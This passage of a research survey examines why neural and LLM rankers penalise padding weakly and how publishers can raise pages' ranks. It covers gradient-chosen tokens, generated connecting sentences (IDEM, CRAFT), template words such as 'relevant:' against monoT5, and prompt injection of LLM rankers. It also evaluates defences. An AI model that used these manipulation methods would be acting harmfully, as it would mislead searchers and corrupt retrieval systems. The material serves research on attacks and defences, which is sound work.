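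To test whether the model uses these values, they wrote artificial documents that each repeated a single query word, such as "computer computer computer" for the query "computer science department number". Over most of the range they tried, editing the table to make "computer" count as rarer raised that document's score, and making it count as more common lowered the score.

The researchers tested the matching heads by replacing the heads' outputs with average values. The average score fell from 5.1 to −4.4 for documents with an added query word, and from −2.0 to −4.6 for documents with an added similar word. The heads clearly matter, although a comparison with 13 other heads would have made the test more convincing. The gap between 5.1 and −2.0 also suggests that a similar word is worth much less than an exact match. Without an average for the unaltered documents, it's hard to say how much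 the similar word helped, if at all.

Finally, Lu and colleagues tried to predict MiniLM's scores from these parts alone. Let $r_i$ be the rarity of query token $i$ according to the embedding table, and $M_i$ a weighted sum of its soft term frequencies from the 13 heads. Their formula has the form

$$s\approx\sum_i\left(a_i r_i+b_i M_i+c_i r_i M_i\right)$$

with weights fitted by linear regression. The product $r_iM_i$ plays the role of inverse document frequency times term frequency in BM25. Across 12 datasets, the predictions had a median correlation of 0.84 with MiniLM's actual scores, compared with 0.46 for BM25.

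The comparison gives the formula an advantage, because it uses MiniLM's attention weights and has many more fitted parameters than BM25. A correlation of 0.84 also leaves about 30% of the variation unexplained, so the formula could miss how MiniLM reacts to one added sentence. The formula's rankings had a mean nDCG@10 of 0.45, or 88% of MiniLM's 0.51, but random features reached 0.35 because the task was only to reorder BM25's top ten results.

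How MiniLM handles length is the least certain part of this account. When Lu and colleagues added increasing numbers of random sentences to a document, MiniLM's score fell, as the axiom LNC1 requires. But attention weights in the matching heads rose, even for document words that didn't match the query, whereas a simple length penalty in these heads should have lowered them. Lu and colleagues conclude that the weights mix information about matches, repetition and length, which the model then separates. However, they traced causal paths only for added words, not for added sentences, and they didn't analyse the feed-forward layers that process each token between attention steps. We therefore don't know how MiniLM penalises random sentences, or whether its penalty is weaker than BM25's.

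### Why query-related text produces matches

The matching heads may explain why query-related padding works. A sentence about the query's subject gives these heads more to match, whether or not it answers the question. The heads also match related words, so such a sentence might raise the score without containing any of the query's words. However, the evidence comes from adding single words, and a full sentence also adds many words that match nothing.

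Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) provide further support in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*. They studied MiniLM and two sizes of monoBERT on ten datasets. They ranked MiniLM's attention heads by importance, using gradients to estimate how much each one contributes to a prediction. Eight of the top ten were among Lu and colleagues' matching heads. All three models went through similar stages, processing exact matches in the early and middle layers and matches of meaning in later ones.

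In each model, some heads matched the query much more strongly with relevant passages than with randomly chosen ones. The difference was smaller when Vast and colleagues replaced the random passages with non-relevant ones that a search system had retrieved for the query, and the two heads that had stood out most in monoBERT-large no longer did. The query-related padding in the earlier experiments came from the same kind of passage. If these heads barely distinguish such passages from relevant ones, that may explain why adding them raises the score.

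MiniLM may detect signs that a passage is *not* relevant, whereas monoBERT appears to detect signs that it is. Vast and colleagues blocked all attention in MiniLM except the start marker's attention to itself. The more weight they gave to that remaining link, the more relevant MiniLM rated the passage, with a correlation of 0.92. They tested only one query and one unrelated document, but if the result holds generally, MiniLM should penalise off-topic text more than monoBERT does. The findings may not apply to monoT5, because Vast and colleagues tested only BERT-based models.

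### Causal tests of length and repetition in TAS-B

Savolainen and colleagues looked for length information in TAS-B, a six-layer dense retriever. They used the version of activation patching that Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff introduced in 2024 to study term frequency.

The method needs an edit that reliably changes the score, and the researchers had trouble finding one. Adding a single filler word ("a") did not consistently lower TAS-B's score, and neither did adding "guantanamo", a word that appeared in none of the queries or documents. They eventually added enough copies of "guantanamo" to double each document's length. This difficulty may be the study's most useful result about padding, since under BM25, by contrast, every extra non-query word at least slightly lowers the score of a document that matches the query.

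The baseline input had blank padding tokens in place of the copies of "guantanamo", so that both inputs had the same number of positions. Swapping values between the two runs affected the score only at the start marker in the later layers, whether the added text came first or last. No attention head had an effect comparable to those of the heads that handle term frequency.

Savolainen and colleagues conclude that TAS-B stores document length at the start marker. But TAS-B takes the document's vector from that marker, so anything that affects the score must reach the marker by the last layer. Their edit also changed more than length, since a document that is half "guantanamo" is very strange text. It is more informative that they found no head specialising in length, which suggests TAS-B may not have a separate length penalty like BM25's.

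TAS-B responds to repetition somewhat as BM25 does. In *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, Van Marken and Petcu (2025) added a query word to the end of documents several times and measured the effect of one more copy, using filler words to keep the lengths equal. The effect shrank with each copy, and after about five copies only the other query words still mattered. One more copy lowered the score in about 8% of document pairs when one had already been added, and in 39% when ten had. BM25's score would have risen every time. Keyword stuffing can therefore backfire under TAS-B even without a length penalty.

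These results depend heavily on how researchers build the test documents. Chen and colleagues traced term frequency to four attention heads, but their code put the filler word in the wrong place. After correcting this, van Marken and Petcu found three heads. When they put the query word at the start instead of the end, the same three heads had a negative impact.

### Relevant passages near the start of documents

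Off-topic text lowers a passage's score less at the end than at the start, perhaps because models are trained on documents whose useful parts come early. In *Understanding Performance of Long-Document Ranking Models through Comprehensive Evaluation and Leaderboarding*, Boytsov, Akinpelu and colleagues (2022) looked for MS MARCO's relevant passages in the full web pages. They could match only about 85% of the passages to their pages. About 86% of the matched passages began within the first 477 tokens, although the pages averaged about 1,400 tokens. A separate set of crowd-sourced labels gave a similar figure for early passages, 84%.

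They then built a collection without this skew, called MS MARCO FarRelevant. Each document is made up of MS MARCO passages, and its one relevant passage always starts after the first 512 tokens. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the relevant document's rank. Ordering FarRelevant's candidates at random would give a score of 0.052.

| Model | Text it uses | MS MARCO | FarRelevant | FarRelevant after training on it |
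|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | First 512 tokens | 0.394 | 0.016 | 0.090 |
| BERT | Best-scoring chunk | 0.392 | 0.297 | 0.328 |
| Longformer | Long input | 0.412 | 0.233 | 0.399 |
| MOSAIC | Long input | 0.421 | 0.120 | 0.397 |

The first model was bound to fail because it never processed the relevant passage. Longformer and MOSAIC did process it, and they scored well after training on 50,000 FarRelevant queries. Their earlier low scores therefore came from what they had learned from MS MARCO, not from an inability to handle long text.

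The rankers may have learned about more than position. FarRelevant's documents are assembled from randomly selected passages, with the relevant one among them, so the collection is effectively also a test of very heavy padding. MOSAIC might have scored low because it gave too little weight to late text, or because the surrounding passages obscured the answer. Scoring chunks separately avoids both problems, so its better result doesn't show which one mattered.

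*Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) measured the effect of position in natural passages by grouping questions by where the answer appears. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, nDCG@10 fell from 0.85 when the answer began in the first 100 characters to 0.71 when it began after 500. On a set of longer passages, ColBERTv2's score fell from 0.89 for answers in the first third to 0.64 for answers in the last third. BM25's scores barely changed, so the questions with late answers probably weren't harder. The three re-rankers' scores also barely changed.

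That seems to conflict with the injection experiments, where monoT5 and other re-rankers penalised off-topic text much more when it came at the start. The re-rankers were different, but so were the measurements. A re-ranker can rank a passage with a late answer above passages with no answer, while still scoring it a little lower than if the answer had come first. That small difference could decide which of several good passages ranks first.

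Dense retrievers seem to develop their preference for early text before they are trained on MS MARCO. The same paper summarises 2024 findings by Coelho and colleagues that the preference first appears during contrastive pretraining, in which a model learns to give related texts similar vectors. Training on MS MARCO then strengthened it.

### Short, early and literal text

Fayyaz and colleagues found that dense retrievers score a single answer sentence higher than the same sentence followed by more text, which seems to contradict the idea that added text is penalised only weakly. The retrievers also scored a document higher when the answer sentence came first, and when the document used the same form of a name as the query. For instance, for a query about the "US", they scored documents with "US" higher than ones with "United States".

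They then combined these preferences in one test. One document named the query's subject twice and added a sentence that mentioned it without giving the answer. The other contained the answer, with four unrelated sentences before it and the same four after it. Each of the eight retrievers preferred the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. ReasonIR-8B had the highest rate, at 8.0%, and ColBERTv2's was 7.6%. Because the two documents differed in length, position and repetition, the test doesn't show which difference mattered most.

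Rankers can prefer short text and still penalise padding only weakly, for three reasons. The first is that the preference may depend on the type of model. Fayyaz and colleagues tested dense retrievers but no cross-encoders. They suggest that compressing a whole document into one vector causes a "pollution effect", in which unrelated text dilutes the answer. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

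The penalty also depends heavily on how much text is added. Suppose a retriever averages its token vectors, and the query's inner product is 0.8 with the useful text and 0.1 with the rest. Adding 20 off-topic tokens to a useful 60-token passage lowers the score from 0.8 to $0.75\cdot0.8+0.25\cdot0.1=0.625$, while adding 180 to a 20-token answer lowers it to $0.1\cdot0.8+0.9\cdot0.1=0.17$. This is only a rough picture, because real token vectors change with their context. The injection experiments were closer to the first case, and Fayyaz and colleagues' experiment was closer to the second, because it added the rest of a document to one sentence.

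Finally, the studies measured different things. Fayyaz and colleagues report a paired t-statistic, the average score difference divided by its standard error. A small penalty that hardly varies between documents can produce a large t-statistic but move a page down only a few places. Contriever, which both studies tested, scored most passages lower when Parry and colleagues added off-topic text to the end, but the average drop was only about five places.

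The extra text in Fayyaz and colleagues' longer documents also never named the query's subject, whereas query-related padding often does. In a separate analysis, they found that scores rose the more often a document named the subject and fell as the document got longer. This resembles the trade-off in BM25, where adding a sentence with a query word can raise a document's score even though it makes the document longer.

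Not all dense retrievers work this way. NV-embed-v2, which combines its token vectors with an extra attention layer, was almost unaffected by answer position in *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap*. NV-embed and GritLM were also robust to document length in *MultiConIR*, with win rates of 63% and 59% on documents padded with filler to 1,024 words.

### Explanations for the weak penalty

For models like ColBERT, which keep a vector for every token, the scoring formula itself provides a partial explanation. It finds the best match in the document for each query token and adds up the results:

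$$s(q,d)=\sum_i\max_j\,q_i\cdot d_j$$

An added token can raise a maximum but can't lower one, so the score can fall only if the added text changes the vectors of the original tokens. In a causal model, each token's vector depends only on earlier tokens, so text added at the end can't change the original vectors or lower the score, apart from any effect of special end tokens.

*Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics* (2026) reports results that fit this reasoning. The longer the text added to a collection, the more it damaged the rankings of a causal model of this type. Models whose tokens also depend on later text had a weaker length bias, mainly at extreme lengths, and a single-vector model had no significant bias. ColBERT's tokens also depend on later text, which fits its average loss of zero places when off-topic text was added at the end.

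Cross-encoders have no such guarantee. The matching heads explain why query-related text can raise a score, but not why off-topic text lowers it so little. Perhaps off-topic text leaves the existing matches mostly intact, and the model's length signal is too weak to offset them much. That would fit what Lu and colleagues found, but nobody has measured how strong the length signal is.

Skewed training data has also not been proven to cause the position effect in short passages. Boytsov and colleagues measured where relevant passages begin within whole web pages, which is weak evidence of where the answer falls within a 56-word passage. To test this explanation, researchers could train two copies of a re-ranker, one on ordinary passages and one on passages with their sentences shuffled, then add off-topic text at each position.

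Parry and colleagues' attention bleed-through hypothesis also remains a conjecture, but existing methods could test it. Vast and colleagues blocked document tokens from exchanging information with each other and found that ranking quality fell only once the block reached about the middle layers. If off-topic text avoids a penalty because relevance carries over from nearby sentences, blocking that exchange should make the text lower a page's score more.

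## Edits optimised against a particular ranker

An adversarial attack uses a ranker to search for an effective edit, so its success depends largely on how much the publisher can find out about the target ranker. Padding a page requires no knowledge of the ranker.

### White-box, black-box and surrogate settings

In a white-box setting, the publisher has the ranker's weights. This makes it possible to compute gradients, which estimate how the score would change if a token changed. If a token has the vector $x$ and the gradient of the score at that token is $g$, swapping in a token with the vector $v$ changes the score by roughly

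$$(v-x)\cdot g$$

One calculation gives a rough estimate for every token in the vocabulary, so the publisher needs to run the ranker only on the most promising ones.

In a black-box setting, the publisher can submit queries and see the order of the results, but not the scores or weights. This is closer to the position of someone who wants to rank higher on a commercial search engine.

A surrogate is a second ranker that stands in for the one the publisher can't inspect. The publisher collects rankings from the real system and trains the surrogate to score higher-ranked pages above lower-ranked ones. The publisher then searches for an edit that works on the surrogate and hopes it also works on the real system.

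### Synonyms, tokens and connecting sentences

*PRADA* (2022) introduced a method that replaces important words in a document with near-synonyms. It chooses which words to replace using a surrogate, a model that imitates the target ranker. The document keeps roughly the same length and meaning, so any gain in rank comes from wording alone.

Later that year, Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022), in *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, used full access to the ranker to choose a few tokens by gradient and add them to a document. They then measured how far the document moved among 100 candidates. On MS MARCO passages, adding three tokens at the start moved passages from below rank 50 into the top three on average. Three other tokens could push highly ranked passages down to rank 94 or lower. Randomly chosen tokens had much less effect. On a collection of longer web pages, tokens at the start of a page moved it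 much further than tokens anywhere else.

About half of the tokens that raised a document's rank were query words, so the edits were partly keyword stuffing. The other tokens are harder to explain, because words such as "tornadoes" and "hurricane" recurred for unrelated queries although they were neither common in the collection nor strongly associated with relevance labels. BM25 can't have this weakness because words from outside the query don't raise a document's score.

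*Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023) introduces IDEM, which adds a whole sentence to the page because a string of stray tokens is easy to spot. BART, a text-generating model, receives the query and the passage with a gap between them, and fills the gap with a short sentence that connects the two. IDEM generates up to 500 such sentences, then chooses one and a position for it by weighing the surrogate's score against how well the sentence fits the surrounding text.

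Chen and colleagues attacked the cross-encoder MiniLM with three surrogate models. They trained the first on MiniLM's rankings for 6,837 queries, the second on its rankings for 200, and the third on a different dataset without using MiniLM's output. The table gives the share of passages originally ranked between 51 and 100 that reached the top ten.

| Edit | 6,837 queries | 200 queries | Other dataset |
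|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms (PRADA) | 3.5% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Tokens at the start (Wang and colleagues) | 81.3% | 33.2% | 43.4% |
| Connecting sentence (IDEM) | 87.4% | 74.8% | 65.3% |

IDEM depends less on a good surrogate because the surrogate only selects from sentences that BART has already written. The third surrogate was barely better than BM25 at ranking, yet IDEM still got about two-thirds of the passages into the top ten with it.

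The researchers also tried copying the query to the start of each passage, which needs no surrogate or search. That put 86.9% of the passages in the top ten, about the same as IDEM with its best surrogate and more than IDEM with the other two. For these passages, optimisation therefore improved rank almost no more than keyword stuffing did, but it produced more natural text. IDEM's passages were about as predictable to a language model as the originals, while copying the query made passages less predictable and the added tokens made them far less so.

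### One added word

Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *One Word is Enough*, asked how small an edit could be and still raise a passage's rank. They represented each query word as a vector, averaged the vectors, and took the vocabulary word closest to the average. This is probably often a query word or a closely related word. They inserted this word into a passage in one of three ways, and re-ranked BM25's top 100 with the edited passage in place of the original.

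An attempt counted as a success if the passage rose by at least one place. The table gives the success rate and then the average number of places gained for the 2019 and 2020 TREC Deep Learning queries.

| Edit | BERT, 2019 | BERT, 2020 | monoT5, 2019 | monoT5, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert the word at the start | 57%, 8.2 | 44%, 4.2 | 57%, 9.2 | 50%, 5.6 |
| Replace the most similar word | 38%, 4.6 | 31%, 2.1 | 54%, 7.5 | 46%, 4.3 |
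| Insert at the best of 20 positions | 91%, 13.0 | 87%, 9.5 | 65%, 11.8 | 59%, 8.0 |
| Replace many words (PRADA) | 97%, 17.8 | 98%, 20.1 | 70%, 11.6 | 60%, 7.4 |

The study's headline figure of 91% applies only to BERT on the 2019 queries with white-box access. The white-box method uses gradients to find 20 promising positions, tries the word in each, and keeps the highest-scoring version. monoT5 was more resistant, with a success rate of about 60% to 65%. The first two methods need no access to the ranker and raised the passage's rank in 31% to 57% of cases.

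The PRADA results in this table are also white-box, because Karmakar and colleagues gave PRADA the ranker's own gradients instead of a surrogate's. These results can't be compared directly with PRADA's results in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

Passages between about rank 40 and rank 80 were the easiest to move. A passage that climbs 13 places from rank 60 reaches rank 47, where few people will see it. Karmakar and colleagues argue that such gains can still matter in a system with several stages. If only the top 50 passages go on to a model that needs more computation, this passage would now be among those ranked again. The argument is reasonable, but they didn't test such a system.

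### Training an LLM to write the sentence

IDEM has to generate and check hundreds of sentences for each passage. *Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, 2026) describes CRAFT, a method that instead trains large language models (LLMs) to write effective sentences directly. First, an LLM read the top five results for a query and wrote sentences to add to a lower-ranked passage. MiniLM ranked the altered passages, and the LLM revised its sentences based on the rankings. The researchers then fine-tuned other LLMs on the most successful examples, and trained them further to prefer sentences that moved a passage into the top ten over ones that narrowly failed to.

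The sentences CRAFT adds could not answer the query or contain it outright, but each had to include at least five key terms (or close equivalents) from the query and the top results. They are therefore query-related padding. For a query about how to fill out an income tax return, CRAFT took a passage about employee business expenses and added an opening sentence saying that filling out such returns involves careful review of each section. The passage rose from rank 72 to rank 4.

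The next table gives the share of altered passages that reached the top ten, for the better of the two trained LLMs. "Middle" passages started between ranks 51 and 100 under MiniLM, and "bottom" passages were the last five of 1,000.

| Ranker | Middle, MS MARCO | Middle, TREC 2019 | Bottom, MS MARCO | Bottom, TREC 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 44.5% | 79.5% | 22.2% | 56.9% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 43.1% | 72.3% | 23.5% | 52.6% |
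| ELECTRA | 43.1% | 76.2% | 17.0% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 27.6% | 53.7% | 4.6% | 26.5% |
| RankZephyr | 19.0% | 41.1% | 5.6% | 23.5% |

The first three are cross-encoders, Qwen3-Embedding is a dense retriever, and RankZephyr is an LLM that reorders lists of passages. Sentences developed against MiniLM worked almost as well on the other two cross-encoders, which were also trained on MS MARCO. They worked less well on Qwen3-Embedding and RankZephyr, but still moved a large minority of the middle passages into RankZephyr's top ten on the TREC queries.

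The lower MS MARCO figures probably understate the usual success rate. Of the 1,000 queries that Bigdeli and colleagues sampled, 125 yielded no strong training examples. All 125 went into the test set of 200, so most of the test queries had already proved difficult for the method. The TREC queries were not selected this way, and earlier methods also did much better on them than on the MS MARCO queries.

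CRAFT's advantage over those methods is mostly on the hardest passages. On TREC 2019, EMPRA, an earlier method that also adds sentences, got 78.7% of middle passages into MiniLM's top ten, and CRAFT got 79.5%. For bottom passages, EMPRA got 44.2% and CRAFT got 56.9%.

Bigdeli and colleagues write that the trained LLM needs no further access to the ranker. However, their procedure for producing the final text uses the ranker to rank several versions of each passage and keeps the best. The MiniLM results therefore seem to depend on continued access. The results for the other four rankers are better evidence of what a publisher could achieve without access to the ranker it is targeting, provided that MiniLM chose the versions in those tests too.

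### Optimised text for LLM re-rankers

Text developed for another model was used against RankZephyr. In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) optimised text directly against LLMs that rank products. The LLM receives a request and a list of product descriptions, and returns the products in order. The method adds up to 30 tokens to one description, choosing each token both to raise the product's rank and to read naturally.

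The researchers shuffled the list ten times for each product, because LLMs can favour items in certain positions. They expected an average rank of 5.5 without the added text. With the text, the average ranged from 2.4 to 5.3, depending on the model and product type. All four models were open and had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

When Xing and colleagues chose the tokens only for readability, the product's average rank under Llama-3.1 8B was 5.81, compared with 3.69 when they optimised for both readability and rank. Making the description longer with fluent text therefore did not improve the product's rank.

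Text optimised on Llama-3.1 8B worked nearly as well on the other open models, where the average rank for cameras was between 3.3 and 3.9. On OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.1, the average rank was 5.76, which is no better than the 5.5 Xing and colleagues expected with no added text, though they describe the result as partial effectiveness. They calculated that baseline instead of measuring it, so a small effect is possible, but the experiment is not good evidence of one.

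*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* instead studies embedded commands, in models that compare two documents, pick the best of a set, or order a whole list. It counts successes only among valid answers, so a command that made the model produce unusable output would not count as a failure.

### Words from monoT5's own prompt

monoT5 has a related weakness, although it does not follow commands. Its input template ends with the label "Relevant:". Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*, added words from this template to passages. The same edit can be used for every query, and the publisher needs to know only the template.

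One study re-ranked BM25's top 1,000 passages and reported the best combination of position and number of repetitions for each added word. Under the base version of monoT5, repeating "relevant:" five times at the start moved passages up by an average of 64 places on the 2019 queries and 51 on the 2020 queries. About three-quarters of passages rose. Under BM25, adding the word even once moved passages down by about 22 places, and none rose.

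Adding "relevant: false" worked better than adding "relevant: true", and the unrelated label "information:" raised passages by 57 places on the 2019 queries, nearly as much as "relevant:". These results don't fit the idea that the added words trick monoT5 into answering "true". Text that looks like part of the template may be enough to disturb the score.

The effect also varied unpredictably with the size of the model. Adding "Relevant:" moved passages up 13 places under the small version and 15 under the large one, but down 4 under the largest, 3-billion-parameter version. Under that version, the word "important" raised passages by 42 places. The cross-encoder ELECTRA has no prompt template, yet adding "important" or "significant" raised passages by more than 25 places. The problem therefore extends beyond prompt words, and a filter for "relevant" would not remove it.

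Passages that already ranked near the top moved much less in either direction, so the average gain of 64 places in a list of 1,000 mostly reflects movement among passages that started lower.

### Access, first-stage retrieval and readers

A publisher rarely has a search engine's weights, so the white-box results are best treated as an upper limit. The black-box results are more worrying because a publisher could optimise edits against a freely available ranker, as long as it resembles the search engine's model closely enough. IDEM worked with a surrogate that had never been trained on the target's rankings, and CRAFT's sentences worked on several types of ranker. But all the targets were research models that ranked by text alone. Live search engines also use signals such as links and clicks, which added words don't change.

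An edited page must also be retrieved in the first stage before it can be re-ranked. Wang, Chen, Karmakar, Bigdeli and their respective colleagues all attacked the re-ranking step, and Chen and colleagues say they left retrieval untested. A page with added sentences full of query terms would probably pass BM25 easily, and may also rank higher there. Replacing words with synonyms is riskier because it can remove query words.

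Parry and colleagues' prompt-word study is the only one of these studies that also measured how BM25 responded. They had two LLMs paraphrase passages and work in words such as "relevant" and "true". On the 2019 queries, this raised passages by 2 to 3 places under monoT5 but lowered them by 15 to 27 under BM25. When the LLMs added a summary sentence to the start, passages rose by 2 to 4 places under both rankers. Adding text therefore seems safer for a publisher than rewriting existing text when BM25 selects the candidates.

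The other studies used BM25 only to fetch candidates, so they don't show that neural rankers are easier to manipulate than BM25, which also rewards added query words. But neural rankers are clearly easier to manipulate with words unrelated to the query, such as "tornadoes" or "important".

To test whether readers would notice the edits, Chen and colleagues gave computer science graduate students 32 passages altered by each method, mixed with 32 originals, and asked which were normal. Two students judged each passage. They called 69% of the originals normal, compared with 64% or 78% of IDEM's passages, depending on how many candidate sentences IDEM had to choose from. The figure was 50% for added tokens, 45% for PRADA's synonyms and 36% for copied queries. The sample is too small to distinguish IDEM's passages from the originals, but the students were clearly more suspicious of copied queries.

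Bigdeli and colleagues used only software to check CRAFT's text, which scored about as high as the original text for grammar and fluency. Such checks can miss a sentence that is well written but out of place. For a query about the length of a day on Venus, CRAFT added a sentence about the planet to a passage about waiting times for disability hearings. Any reader would notice the mismatch, and the added sentence did not lift the passage into the top ranks.

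Finally, a high success rate can mean very little to a publisher. When Bigdeli and colleagues retested PRADA on middle passages from TREC 2019, it improved the rank of 73% but put only 1.6% in the top ten. CRAFT improved the rank of 99.9% and put 79.5% in the top ten. The top-ten rate matters far more to a publisher who wants visitors, though it doesn't measure how often the page came first.

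## Tests of defences

A defence against padding has to lower the rank of altered pages without disrupting the other results. Researchers have tried filtering pages before ranking, adjusting the ranker's score, retraining the ranker, and averaging its scores over many copies of a page with different parts hidden. In most tests they chose the attack in advance, but a real publisher can try another method once a page drops in rank. How well a defence works on unfamiliar text therefore matters at least as much as its main reported result.

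### Filtering pages before ranking

Older filters look for signs of spam and work well on crude edits. In a test in *PRADA*, one spam detector caught over 99% of pages stuffed with query words but, at the same threshold, under 20% of pages altered with synonyms. *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval* (2023) also considers filters based on grammatical acceptability and on perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. These filters have little to detect in padding made of ordinary sentences, such as the fluent text Bigdeli and colleagues trained LLMs to write.

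A classifier trained on examples of padding can detect subtler signs of it. Tamber and Lin trained two classifiers on MS MARCO passages, half of them altered. Some altered passages were unrelated text with query words added, and others were relevant passages with one to three sentences inserted. The inserted sentences were drawn at random from MS MARCO for the first classifier and were potentially hateful for the second. The table gives both classifiers' error rates, including on collections that neither was trained on.

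| Collection | Trained on random: clean flagged | Random missed | Hateful missed | Trained on hateful: clean flagged | Random missed | Hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC DL 2019 | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 26.3% | 0.5% |
| TREC DL 2020 | 1.2% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 24.8% | 1.6% |
| FiQA (finance) | 3.2% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 12.6% | 12.9% | 0.4% |
| SciFact (science) | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 12.2% | 0.8% |
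| TREC-COVID | 1.4% | 8.9% | 12.7% | 1.2% | 23.7% | 5.3% |

Both classifiers caught nearly all insertions of the kind they had trained on, except on TREC-COVID. The classifier trained on hateful sentences missed about a quarter of the inserted random sentences on TREC Deep Learning. It also flagged 12.6% of the unaltered finance passages, perhaps because they come from informal posts that often contain coarse language.

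Tamber and Lin emphasise these failures, but the classifier trained on random sentences did fairly well. It missed at most 2.2% of hateful sentences outside TREC-COVID, although it had never been trained on them. Varied training examples seem to help a lot. The test was still fairly easy, because every sentence was inserted unchanged, whereas a publisher could have an LLM fit the sentence to the passage.

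False alarms also add up in a large collection. At a rate of 1.2%, about 106,000 of MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages would be wrongly flagged. Tamber and Lin report error rates but not the quality of the filtered results, so we don't know how many of those passages a searcher would have wanted.

*Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval* warns that a classifier given the query can also discard relevant documents, because attackers imitate relevance to the query. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for a very simple filter in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*. They planted pages containing the full query, then rejected any page that contained at least 95% of the query's words, weighted by rarity.

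The filter removed every planted page. On SciFact it lowered ordinary nDCG@10 only from 0.465 to 0.440, but on NFCorpus, a medical collection, ordinary nDCG@10 fell from 0.267 to 0.134. NFCorpus queries have about 2.5 usable words on average, so many good pages contain all of them. A stricter threshold of 40% also stopped most planted pages that contained just four of the query's words, but ordinary nDCG@10 fell below 0.09 on both collections.

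### Penalising promotion in the ranker's score

Parry and colleagues kept the suspicious pages and lowered their scores instead. They trained a classifier to recognise promotional text, ran it over short windows of each passage, and combined the result with the ranker's score:

$$S(q,d)=\alpha\,S_{\text{ranker}}(q,d)+(1-\alpha)\left(1-\max_{w\in d}P(\text{promotion}\mid w)\right)$$

Here $w$ is a window of text and $\alpha$ sets the balance between relevance and the promotion penalty. (The paper prints the maximum of $1-P$, which would let one clean window clear a whole passage. The version above fits the authors' description better.)

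Suppose the ranker's scores run from 0 to 1 and $\alpha=0.6$. A good answer with a relevance score of 0.95 and a promotion probability of 0.1 gets a combined score of 0.93. If the publisher adds an advertisement that raises the promotion probability to 0.9 and leaves relevance unchanged, the combined score falls to 0.61. A clean but irrelevant passage with a relevance score of 0.05 gets 0.39. The advertisement therefore moves the passage below clean good answers but leaves it above clean irrelevant text.

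Parry and colleagues tested the penalty by adding altered copies of the 100 candidates for each query, so that originals and copies competed. When the copies ended with a promotional sentence from GPT-3.5, the penalty raised monoT5's nDCG@10 by 0.100, to 0.606. The mean reciprocal rank of the promotional copies fell from 0.406 to 0.134. The penalty also raised nDCG@10 by 0.097 for ColBERT, 0.096 for Contriever and 0.058 for BM25.

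These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the $\alpha$ that gave the best nDCG@10, apparently on the same queries they used to measure the gains. It is harder to judge how much the penalty harms ordinary search. monoT5's mean reciprocal rank for relevant passages fell by 0.035, which was not statistically significant, but every list in this test contained promotional copies, so the result does not show how the penalty affects lists without them.

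The classifier was trained on propaganda in news articles, so its training data included none of the promotional text. When the promotion came at the end of a passage, it detected 94% of the fixed sentences from Wikipedia's rejected edits, but only 50% of those written by GPT-3.5 and 43% of those written by Llama 2. Without the windows, it detected 12%, 23% and 18%, respectively. Parry and colleagues argue that windows help because they keep relevant text from masking the promotion. A simpler explanation is that the classifier was trained on short spans, and a window is more like those than a full passage is.

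They consider the classifier precise enough that false positives should do little harm, since about 86% of the passages it flagged in the GPT-3.5 test did contain promotion. But half of the passages in that test were promotional. The published figures imply that the classifier flagged about 8% of clean passages. If only 1% of a collection were promotional, roughly one flagged passage in 17 would contain promotion. This method only lowers a flagged passage's score, which is less harmful than removing the passage, but a good answer flagged by mistake could still drop off the first page.

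### Cautious instructions for LLM judges

The easiest defence is to change an LLM judge's prompt. Tamber and Lin told GPT-4o to give a 0 to passages with irrelevant harmful content, and never to give full marks to passages containing completely unrelated text.

On the TREC 2019 queries, this defence cut the share of full marks among passages with random sentences from 42.5% to 9.8%. Among passages with hateful sentences, the share that got at least grade 2 fell from 76.9% to 16.9%. About 90% of passages with random sentences still got at least grade 2, which the grading scale permits.

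The new prompt made GPT-4o agree less with human assessors on unaltered passages. Its average error rose from 0.563 to 0.637 of a grade on the 2019 queries and from 0.461 to 0.564 on the 2020 ones. Passages cut from web pages often include stray text, and GPT-4o may have marked some down for text that the assessors ignored. Tamber and Lin leave the cause to further study. The 13% to 22% increase in error is substantial for a judge used mainly to replace human assessors.

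### Training the ranker on altered documents

None of these defences changes the ranker itself. *An Axiomatic Approach to Regularizing Neural Ranking Models* does, by penalising a model during training whenever it breaks a retrieval axiom. The training loss for a relevant document $d^+$ and a non-relevant one $d^-$ is

$$\ell=\max\{0,\epsilon-(s(q,d^+)-s(q,d^-))\}+\lambda\sum_{d\in\{d^+,d^-\}}\max\{0,\mu-\delta_i(s(q,d)-s(q,d^{(i)}))\}$$

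The first part is standard and requires the relevant document to score higher by a margin of $\epsilon$. The second part compares each document with a copy $d^{(i)}$, altered according to axiom $i$. The sign $\delta_i$ is $+1$ if the original should score higher and $-1$ if the copy should. The margin $\mu$ is the required difference in score, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to these comparisons.

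For LNC1, the altered copy has random vocabulary words inserted at random positions, and the original should score higher. Suppose $\mu=0.1$ and the original scores 2.00. If the altered copy scores 2.05, the loss before weighting is $0.1+0.05=0.15$. The loss is zero if the copy scores 1.90 or less.

The researchers tried this on the older ranker C-KNRM, with 10,000 training queries. Without the axioms, its mean reciprocal rank on unaltered MS MARCO passages was 0.154. Training it to reward extra query words raised the score to 0.196, and training it to penalise missing ones raised the score to 0.184. Training on LNC1 alone lowered the score to 0.115. Using all the axioms together gave the best result, 0.200. With the full training set, the combined axioms raised the score only from 0.261 to 0.269.

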